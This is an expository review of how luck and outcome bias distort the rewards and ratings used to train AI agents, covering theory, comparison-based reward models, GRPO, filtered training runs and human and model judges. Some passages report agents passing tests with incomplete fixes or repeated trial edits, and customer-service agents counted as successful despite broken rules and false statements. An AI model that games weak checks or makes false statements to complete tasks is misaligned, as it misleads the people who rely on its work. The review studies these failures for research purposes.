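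*Skill or Luck?* (2024) similarly divides the total reward of a run into what the agent earns on average, the effect of its actions and the effect of chance. An agent that picks each courier half the time earns 0.825 per parcel on average. Picking the better courier adds 0.125 and a late delivery subtracts 0.95, so the agent's actual reward is zero. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the chance part still averages zero when the agent sees only part of its situation.

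Luck takes longer to average out when it affects many runs at once. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) works through a one-step task with eight attempts and a 10% chance that bad luck wipes out a reward. The training update is the same on average whether luck affects each attempt separately or all eight together, but the update's variance is more than twice as large in the second case (0.0058 against 0.0026).

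### What theory says about results alone

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the best theoretical case for relying on results. They compare feedback on every step with a single total for each run. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then trains on those step rewards. The error in predicting how well an agent will do is at most proportional to

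H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

H is the number of steps in a run and n is the number of runs. C measures how much more often the new agent takes some action in some situation than the agent that produced the data. The full bound also depends on how many reward functions the developer considers and how much confidence is required. Guaranteeing the same error may require eight times as much data if runs are twice as long, and ten times as much if C is ten times as large. These are large increases, but they are far smaller than the exponential growth that many researchers had feared.

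*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that gather their own data as they learn. It also gives a two-step problem in which totals are far less useful than step rewards. Doubling the reward function's dimensions means that an agent with step rewards needs about four times as many runs, while the minimum number of runs for an agent that sees only totals is roughly squared, so a thousand could become a million.

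Both papers assume the totals are correct, at least on average. A rater with outcome bias can meet that condition when rating on a scale. Both papers also cover pairwise preferences, but only if raters compare total rewards according to the logistic formula and the learner sees the same runs as the raters.

### Comparisons count wins, not amounts

Suppose a safe action always yields 0.7. A risky one yields 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, so its expected value is only 0.45. When the risky action succeeds, its rating is 0.45 + 0.55b, which is above 0.7 once b exceeds about 0.45. From then on, the risky action wins 95% of comparisons with the safe one. These are the ratings when b = 0.5:

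| Result of the risky action | How often | Rating of the risky action | Rating of the safe action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 95% | 0.725 | 0.7 | Risky |
| Disaster | 5% | −4.775 | 0.7 | Safe |
| Average rating | – | 0.45 | 0.7 | Safe |

The risky action wins by 0.025 points and loses by 5.475, but each comparison counts once. A logistic reward model chooses the gap between two scores that reproduces how often one action beats the other:

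Gap = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The reward model therefore puts the risky action ahead by 2.94. More comparisons only make the developer more certain of this figure.

Inconsistent raters reduce the gap but don't usually reverse it. If raters judge only by results and choose by the logistic formula with a sensitivity of 2, they still prefer the risky action about 61% of the time. They prefer the safe action more often only if the sensitivity is below about a third. At that level they choose almost at random, but how often they prefer an action depends roughly on how much better its result is, so the size of the disaster affects the ratings. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds a related pattern when people with different preferences supply the comparisons. The loss in average utility from the usual training method can grow exponentially with the raters' sensitivity.

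In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Luck is one kind of hidden context if the rater has seen the result and the reward model scores only the decision. They prove that when there is hidden context, a logistic reward model ranks options by how often they beat the other options on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A model fitted by least squares to scale ratings recovers the expected value instead.

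The two methods agree if luck has the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. Comparisons are therefore reliable enough when the options are about equally risky. Otherwise, no algorithm can always recover the correct order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Comparisons can also make an agent too cautious, because a large win counts no more than a narrow one. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option had a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth exactly their number, and the others were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal probability. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins. That share is 89% for an option worth 0.79 for certain, but only 50% for one worth either 1.8 or nothing, which averages 0.9.

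If the reward model also received the result, luck would no longer be hidden from it. The model would then give the disaster its own low score, but training would still have to determine how low. If raters judge by results with a sensitivity of 1, they prefer the disaster to the safe result about once in 44,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons than that, a developer would learn that the disaster is worse but have little idea how much worse.

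Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each option, so that a developer can compare options by the bottom of their ranges. They tested it on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, and their most successful version did so for 13%. Choosing by the bottom of the range would probably rule out the risky action in the example above, but it would also rule out some risks worth taking.

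### When bad luck counts for more

Scale ratings have a problem of their own if raters give more weight to bad luck than to good luck. Let b₊ be the weight on good luck and b₋ the weight on bad luck. Upward and downward surprises are equally large on average, so the average rating is

E[R] = Q − (b₋ − b₊) × U

Here U is the average upward surprise, counting bad luck as zero. An action that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.9, and U is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An action that always yields 0.85 involves no surprise, so its rating stays at 0.85. The first action is better, but it gets a lower average rating once the difference between the weights exceeds 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.56. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, its average rating is 0.846. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to be too cautious, and collecting more of them doesn't correct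 this.

In König-Kersting and colleagues' investment experiment, knowing the result raised the average reward by 10.0 points after a success and lowered it by 8.3 after a failure. If good and bad luck had counted equally, the rise would have been twice the fall, because only one investment in three was expected to succeed. By this model's rough estimate, bad luck counted about 1.7 times as much as good luck. If a third of the investments had succeeded, knowing the result would have lowered the average reward from 18.8 to 16.6. However, the experiment measured rewards, not ratings of decision quality.

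*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) considers a similar problem in robots that move among people. People give rare catastrophes more weight than their probability warrants, and losses more weight than gains. A learner that assumes people average over the possible outcomes may conclude that they dislike an outcome more than they do. The paper proposes learning both how people weigh risk and what they value.

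Weighting bad luck more heavily doesn't correct the error in pairwise comparisons. The risky action already loses every comparison in which the disaster happens, so it still wins the other 95% however low raters score the disaster.

### Training methods that rescale luck

Even when ratings are correct on average, the training method can introduce a bias. A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares the reward for each attempt at a task with the group's average, as the basic method in the ALFWorld experiments does. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

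In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested whether luck averages out on events that depend on chance. A small simulated model had to predict the probability of a yes in each of 20 categories with different true probabilities. With GRPO, it predicted 99% whenever the true probability was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. Its predictions were accurate when GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards was removed. A 4-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern when it predicted the results of real gene experiments. Its stated probabilities were off by 0.29 on average with the division and by 0.04 without it.

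Bereket and Leskovec trace this overconfidence to unequal weights. Once the model mostly predicts high probabilities, its rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen. Training divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so the greater variation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason.

The same division would mislead an agent choosing between the safe action and the risky one. Suppose it tries each action four times, and the ratings depend only on the results. In 81% of such groups no disaster happens, so each risky attempt is rated 1 and each safe attempt 0.7, and the division turns this small difference into credits of +1 and −1. If one disaster happens, its rating is about 9.5 points below the group's average, but the division reduces this gap to 2.6. Averaged over all possible groups,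 the risky action gets a credit of about +0.75 per attempt. Without the division it gets −0.125, which correctly discourages it.

### Rare failures in small batches

An average over many runs can be correct even when most small batches are misleading. For example, a failure with a 1% chance of occurring in each run will not appear in about 60% of 50-run batches (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A developer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

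Suppose an action has a 99% chance of yielding 1 and a 1% chance of yielding −50, for an expected value of 0.49. With b = 0.5, its average rating over 50 runs without a failure is 0.745, higher than that of an action that always yields 0.7. A single failure in the batch lowers the average to 0.235. The wrong action therefore gets the higher rating in about three batches in five and looks very bad in the rest. A developer who trains on one batch can't tell which kind it is.

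A rater who knew about the 1% risk and ignored luck would give the action 0.49 every time. Foresight ratings can therefore include a known risk before it causes a failure, which is an advantage separate from fairness to the agent. If the rater doesn't know about the risk, only more runs or a deliberate search for failures will reveal it.

### Training only on successful runs

Developers often discard failed runs and train the agent to imitate the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard paradigm for agents based on language models. Bad luck can then no longer offset good luck, because the runs that failed through bad luck have been discarded.

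Suppose an agent books 1,000 parcels, half with each of two couriers. The better courier delivers 475 of its 500 parcels on time, and the worse one delivers 350. An agent that imitates the successful runs will choose the better courier 58% of the time, up from 50%. Repeating the method would help further, but 42% of the examples still show the wrong choice. The developer also discards 25 runs in which the agent chose well but the parcel was late.

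The result is worse if the developer keeps only the runs with the highest rewards. With equal numbers of safe and risky runs, a rule that keeps runs with a reward of at least 1 selects all the successful risky runs and none of the safe ones. An agent that imitates the selected runs will always gamble, and will earn 0.45 on average when it could have earned 0.7.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) described this problem in an earlier type of agent. Systems such as Decision Transformer learned from recorded runs to predict which action usually preceded a given total reward. A user could then request a high reward, and the system would imitate the runs that had obtained it.

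In the paper's example, the data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Of the runs that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. An agent that imitates those runs averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17, and it fails this way "even with infinite data".

Paster and colleagues prove that such a system can reliably reach a goal only if selecting the runs that reached it doesn't change the apparent odds of chance events. Selecting winning gambles violates this condition because it makes gambling look safe. Their solution sorts runs into groups that don't depend on how chance turned out, then replaces each run's reward with its group's average. On tasks where the best possible average is 1, this raised the score from −0.02 to 1.00 in the gambling example,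 from 0.80 to 0.99 in the game Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

Discarding failures can still be much better than keeping everything. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a model scored 0.405 on average across five benchmarks before further training. Training on unfiltered runs lowered this to 0.205, and training on the same number of filtered runs raised it to 0.421. Presumably most of the rejected runs were bad rather than unlucky. Even so, a failed run can contain many good decisions. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual check of 20 trajectories, in which at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Its method therefore uses a model to pick out the steps worth learning from.

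### Successful runs with flawed steps

Several studies have measured how often agents succeed despite poor work. The studies sometimes call these runs lucky, but the runs usually succeed because a check missed a mistake or because aimless attempts eventually worked.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 coding-agent runs that had passed their tests. They classified 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. In about a third of the Lucky Passes, the agent had repeated similar edits until something worked. In another third, it had made an incomplete fix that the tests failed to catch. The 10.7% is probably somewhat too high, because the scoring compares each run with other successful runs, and 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes were valid solutions that took an unusual approach.

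Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for broken rules and false statements in simulated customer service. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of business. A model judge identified the violations, and a manual check of 131 cases confirmed about 94%. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but Kimi succeeded without a violation more often (27% against 16%).

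Averaging over more runs corrects for only some of these flaws. An agent that succeeds by trial and error will often fail on another attempt, which lowers its average rating, but an incomplete fix will pass the same inadequate tests every time. *FAPO* (2025) found that 20% to 40% of language models' correct answers came from flawed reasoning. In a simulation of training, this share stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose. Rewarding these answers helped the models improve quickly at first, but could later hold them back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

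Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested whether removing such runs improves training. They collected about 20,000 runs and trained three models on 5,000 successful ones, chosen either at random or for the quality of their steps. The table shows the average score for completing new tasks, from 0 to 1:

| Model | No further training | Random successes | Successes with the best steps |
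|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

For all three models, choosing runs by their steps added a further gain about twice as large as the gain from training on random successes. Wu and colleagues also report larger gains on a stricter measure, but that measure includes the quality of the agent's steps, judged by the same kind of grader that selected the training runs. The scores in the table are better evidence because they depend on what the agent achieved. The selected runs may also have differed in other ways, such as coming from easier tasks or stronger models. Because the grader worked from finished runs, the experiment supports judging the steps as well as the result, but it gives no evidence for hiding the result from the judge.

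## Whether the bias carries over to judging AI agents and to AI judges

The calculations about training assume that raters give luck a certain weight. Most evidence about that weight comes from people judging other people, such as physicians, investors and football managers. People might judge an AI agent differently, and many raters of AI agents are now AI systems.

### Leaving an investment to an algorithm

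Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, studied principals who left a risky financial decision to an agent, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalized the agent, and the researchers varied whether the principal already knew how the investment had performed.

The result strongly influenced the principals' assessments, whether the agent or the algorithm had made the decision. Agents therefore couldn't count on avoiding blame for a loss by using the algorithm. Whether the principal would know the result didn't change how much the agents relied on the algorithm or how much risk they took. People do sometimes anticipate the bias. In Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, agents paid to show their good luck, but those agents could control what the principal saw.

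In both cases the principal was rewarding or penalizing a person. A principal who penalizes that person for the algorithm's loss may be judging the choice to use the algorithm, much as a company might blame a manager for buying bad software. The experiment shows that results still matter when a machine makes the decision, but not how people would rate the machine itself.

### The same gamble by a politician and an algorithm

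For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues gave 5,904 Americans short stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Their main conclusion is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

One of the stories comes close to a test of outcome bias. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The politician or algorithm in charge can save half the town for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. Both options save about half the people on average, if a failed evacuation saves nobody. Between 150 and 200 people read each version:

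| What the decider did | How people rated the politician compared with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Tried to save everyone and failed | More likeable, more moral and less harmful, but equally intentional |
| Tried to save everyone and succeeded | More likeable, more moral and more intentional, and more deserving of a job or promotion |
| Saved half the town for certain | More intentional, but otherwise about the same |

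The researchers found similar results when they replaced the tsunami with a forest fire or a hurricane.

The first row seems to support the conclusion that people judge machines mainly by outcomes, but the second row fits it less well, because people preferred the politician even when the algorithm had just saved 10,000 lives. Perhaps they disliked the idea of a machine risking lives, whatever the result. People preferred the politician after both outcomes, but that doesn't show that outcome bias is stronger for machines. To show that, the gap between judgments of the lucky and unlucky algorithm would have to be larger than the same gap for the politician.

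Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people saw the politician's failure as an honest attempt to do the right thing and the algorithm's failure as a sign of a defect. But readers of the tsunami story knew that the evacuation had an even chance of failing, so the failure gave them no reason to think the algorithm was faulty. In other settings, suspecting a defect could be reasonable, because every copy of a program shares the same faults and one crash can be a warning about thousands of future runs.

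According to a statistical model fitted to dozens of stories, people judge machines almost entirely by perceived harm, but judge other people by perceived harm multiplied by perceived intention (*Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Scientific American).

Suppose people score harm and intention from 0 to 1, and an accident has an intention of 0.1. If the harm rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the product of harm and intention, which the model uses for people, rises by only 0.06. The harm alone, which it uses for machines, rises by 0.6. The severity of an accident should therefore matter much more when a machine caused it. For a deliberate act with an intention of 0.9, the product rises by 0.54, almost as much as the harm alone. (The real model also has fitted weights, so these figures only show its shape.) An AI agent's failure through bad luck is an accident, so if the model is right,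 the result might count for more against the agent than against an employee who had made the same choice.

This prediction goes well beyond the evidence. The stories usually kept the result the same and changed who had acted. For example, people forgave a human driver more readily than a driverless car after the same accident. The statistical model does compare different amounts of harm, but the more harmful stories also differed in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of luck. People also rated how moral and how harmful an action was, not how good the decision was given the information available.

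Differences in how people judge humans and machines can also be hard to reproduce. An earlier study found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway mine train towards one worker to save four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated this with 200 people and found only a slight, non-significant effect in the same direction. No one seems to have independently replicated their own conclusion about intentions and outcomes. *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, tested whether people judge machines more like humans when the machines seem more human, but it shares an author with the book.

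Some of the blame for a machine's bad result may also fall on the people behind it. In three stories about offensive advertisements, readers held the company more responsible when an AI system designed the images than when an employee did. A rater who works for an agent's developer might therefore feel that a failed run reflects badly on colleagues, though none of these experiments involved such raters.

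### One score for two advisers

Several AI agents often share a task, and the result arrives only at the end. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people respond in this situation, using data from 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. The player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack.

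The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, but the timing of the attack mattered less. After a bad game, players often delayed their attack instead of changing their defence.

Parakh and Feigh think these players may have taken a loss as a sign that their defence was too weak and held aircraft back in response. They call this biased error attribution, which means blaming the wrong part of a process for a bad result. A rater could make the same mistake with three AI agents that plan, write and check a program. If the program fails its tests, the rater may mark down the wrong agent.

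The study gives only indirect evidence of this, because the researchers inferred whom players blamed from how they played the next game. The statistical models also used counts of switches, so a strategy could have produced more switches just because more people used it. The result wasn't entirely delayed either, because a scoreboard was visible throughout the game.

The researchers also used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the harder games. Scores were higher in the easy games, so anyone who trusted advisers according to the score would have tended to trust the worse ones. Players rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the analysis of blame is based on what they did, not on those ratings.

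### What is known about people who rate agents' runs

There appears to be no published experiment in which paid raters of AI agents saw the same run with different endings, or in which some rated it without seeing the ending. The evidence that such raters have outcome bias is therefore indirect. It comes mainly from studies of people rating physicians, investors and players in games, and from the fact that raters of AI agents usually see the result.

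Two experiments described earlier come closest to testing whether the bias carries over. The human shoppers in the RLHS study lowered their ratings of one chatbot after learning what they had bought, but they also learned from the purchase whether the chatbot's advice had been accurate. In the delivery game with random tunnels, raters could see where the van came out, and the researchers changed only the question they asked the raters.

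Studies of people who label agents' runs mostly report how often the labels agree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of 931 runs on mobile devices and labelled each a success or a failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. They would have agreed about 50% of the time if they had guessed, with the same proportions of successes and failures. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged runs by three computer-using agents. When two people labelled the same run, they agreed 89% to 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues sent disputed runs to two senior reviewers, who examined them together.

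High agreement among raters is reassuring about whether a run succeeded, but it can't rule out outcome bias in their ratings of the agent's decisions. If every rater takes two points off because a parcel arrived late, the ratings will all be two points too low and can still agree. Sending disagreements to senior reviewers doesn't help, because a deduction that every rater makes creates no disagreement, and the reviewers also know the parcel was late.

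Some labels also depend on the result by design. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the annotator marks the step that caused the trouble only if the run failed, so the same step goes unmarked in a run that succeeds. This makes sense for a study of how agents recover from errors, but a developer who trained an agent on such labels would penalize the step only when the run failed, even if it was equally unwise every time.

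Raters can also be wrong about the result. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently good runs from an existing benchmark and found that 8 were false successes. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Because of outcome bias, a rater who believes that a run like this succeeded may also rate the agent's decisions more highly.

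The same work found that an automatic checker agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge. The result may influence the answer more when the question is subjective, but none of these studies tested this.

### Language models that know the ending

Nakayashiki cites two studies that give more direct evidence of how hindsight affects language models' judgements. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (2024), Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment about legal responsibility, and the models showed much larger hindsight effects than people. Those models are now several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

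The other study, *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura and colleagues, 2026), found that models' judgements shifted when they were given a patient's complete medical timeline. A model asked for a diagnosis should use the later information, since a scan from Friday can reveal what was wrong with the patient on Monday. But the shift is a mistake if the question is what the physician should have concluded on Monday.

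Nakayashiki's own experiment separates luck from information more clearly. In it, models wrote lessons after a reliable tool failed by chance. There were 256 invented tasks, such as exporting the nightly sales records, each with two tools that cost the same. A log showed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

In a sample task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. If the better tool fails once more, its record falls only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so the agent should still use it. Nakayashiki checked that this was true in every task.

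The session that chose the next tool also learned how the previous run had ended. That knowledge alone hardly affected the choice, since the 11 models picked the worse tool only 0.4% of the time when their note was irrelevant. A lesson about the failure raised this rate to 11.6%, although the lesson contained no new observation about either tool. At the success rates in the sample task, that increase would cause about 27 extra failures per thousand runs.

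The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the same lesson appeared with a report that the better tool had just succeeded, sessions chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the advice in the lesson caused the effect or whether a second mention of the failure would have been enough.

### Differences between models

Six models accounted for most of the effect. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure, depending on the note they read:

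| Model | Usual lesson | Lesson after an instruction to judge the decision | Lesson after a neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

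Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these conditions. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated effects were about 5 and 3 percentage points, too small to pass the study's strict test for each model.

Each model read only its own lessons, so a model could do well by writing sensible lessons or by ignoring bad ones. One lesson by Claude Opus 5.5 sensibly called the failure "expected variance". Yet 67% of that model's lessons after a failure named the worse tool, the highest share of any model, and it still never chose that tool. Grok's lessons never named the worse tool, but Grok chose it in about one case in ten.

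The instruction for writing lessons may be part of the problem. It came from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents, which uses different instructions after successes and failures. The instruction after a failure is to think about why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which assumes the agent did something wrong.

Nakayashiki tried two changes. The reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the average rate to 7.5% and clearly reduced the harm for three of the six affected models. The other change used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. It lowered the average to 3.1% and clearly reduced the harm for five of the six models. But the neutral instruction changed two things at once, so either could explain the improvement.

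Both changes could also have a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. Every failure in the experiment was a temporary fault, unrelated to the tool's future reliability. A model that was ready to conclude that nothing needed to change might keep using a broken tool. The lesson raised the rate by about 18 percentage points when the log left it unclear whether failures were independent, and by about 4 when the log included a statement that they were.

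### Lucky successes

In other versions of the previous run, the worse tool succeeded by luck. Lessons from these runs made almost no difference. The models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time after reading such a lesson and 0.3% after an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to being an exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of the 256 tasks with the lesson and in none without it.

Good luck clearly affects people's judgments. In the investment experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues, success raised rewards by more than failure lowered them. The models may have resisted the influence of good luck because they could still see in the log that the other tool was much better, and because they weren't asked to find a fault after a success. In the scripted runs, the agent also gave a reason when it chose the better tool but none when it chose the worse one, so a lesson-writer had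 no bad argument to repeat.

The failures may also have misled the models in a way that differs from outcome bias in people. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that led to the wrong choice, and each advises switching to the other tool if an error occurs during a run. This is reasonable advice for a run in progress, but the models applied it to their first choice in the next run. A model could make that mistake without believing that the original decision was bad.

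The experiment therefore shows that a lucky or unlucky result in one run can affect the next through a model's own notes, but it doesn't show that a model would misjudge the earlier decision.

### Correct answers with broken reasoning

Model judges have to rate reasoning, and they might overlook a flaw when the final answer is right. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* with 500 mathematics and science questions from an existing benchmark of biases in model judges. Each question came with two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer than the other. A model had rewritten the clearer answer so that the reasoning was wrong but the result was still right.

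For example, an answer might say that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is true but the reason is nonsense. A judge who had preferred this answer before the change should now prefer the other one. The table shows how often the judges changed their verdict:

| Judge | Correct reaction to the broken reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 97% |
| Five language models from 2026 | 89–97% |
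| Eight decision models, including JEV | 88–99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often missed the error, but the other judges usually detected it. GPT-4o, from 2024, did at least as well as the 2026 language models, so newer models being better doesn't alone explain the difference.

The test is easier than rating agents, because both answers are correct and the result can't favour either. A judge that gave 90% of the marks for the result and 10% for the reasoning would still pass, scoring the answer with sound reasoning 1.0 and the one with broken reasoning 0.9. But it would give only 0.1 to a well-reasoned answer that turned out to be wrong. The test shows that a judge can detect bad reasoning, but not how heavily it weighs the result. Measuring that would require comparing a sound answer that has a bad result with an unsound one that has a good result.

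Chance events, such as a parcel delay, also don't affect whether a mathematical answer is correct, so the test can't show whether a judge would blame an agent for bad luck.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) warns that, without paired comparisons, separate detection rates for different types of fault or different outcomes can make a judge of AI agents seem better at finding faults than it is. For example, a judge that marks every failed run as faulty will catch every fault in those runs, even if it reads none of the steps. It will also mark as faulty every good run that failed by chance, but its detection rate won't include those errors.

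### Replacing human raters with models

Developers can't assume that replacing human raters with models removes outcome bias. Some models were misled by luck when they wrote and followed their own lessons, and the models that resisted it in that setting might still do worse when rating a finished run. The wording of the question also matters. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, JEV's scores for whole runs produced either the best or the worst agent on household tasks, depending on what the researchers asked.

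Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of runs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is still wrong 10% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues tested irrelevant cues, such as an emotional tone or a claimed majority, and found that language models and decision models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two kinds of judge. Nobody has measured whether luck also misleads different models on the same runs, but it would be unwise to count on their errors cancelling out.

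Telling models to ignore the result may not be enough either. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the two answers, but all eight decision models were still biased by it, while the 2026 language models hardly were. Nakayashiki's reminder about decision quality had similarly uneven effects.

Unlike people, models can rate the same run twice without remembering the first rating. A developer could give one session the record up to a decision and another the whole run, including the late parcel, and compare the scores. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a thousand verdicts from a 2026 language model cost between $0.31 and $7.28, although the long record of an agent's run would cost more. A difference between the scores wouldn't prove bias, because a judge may also understand a step better after seeing what followed. But if the developer changes only whether the parcel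 was late, and the record already gives both couriers' true odds, the judge learns nothing more about the choice from the result. Any consistent difference in the scores is then outcome bias, and the developer can hide the tracking page from that judge.
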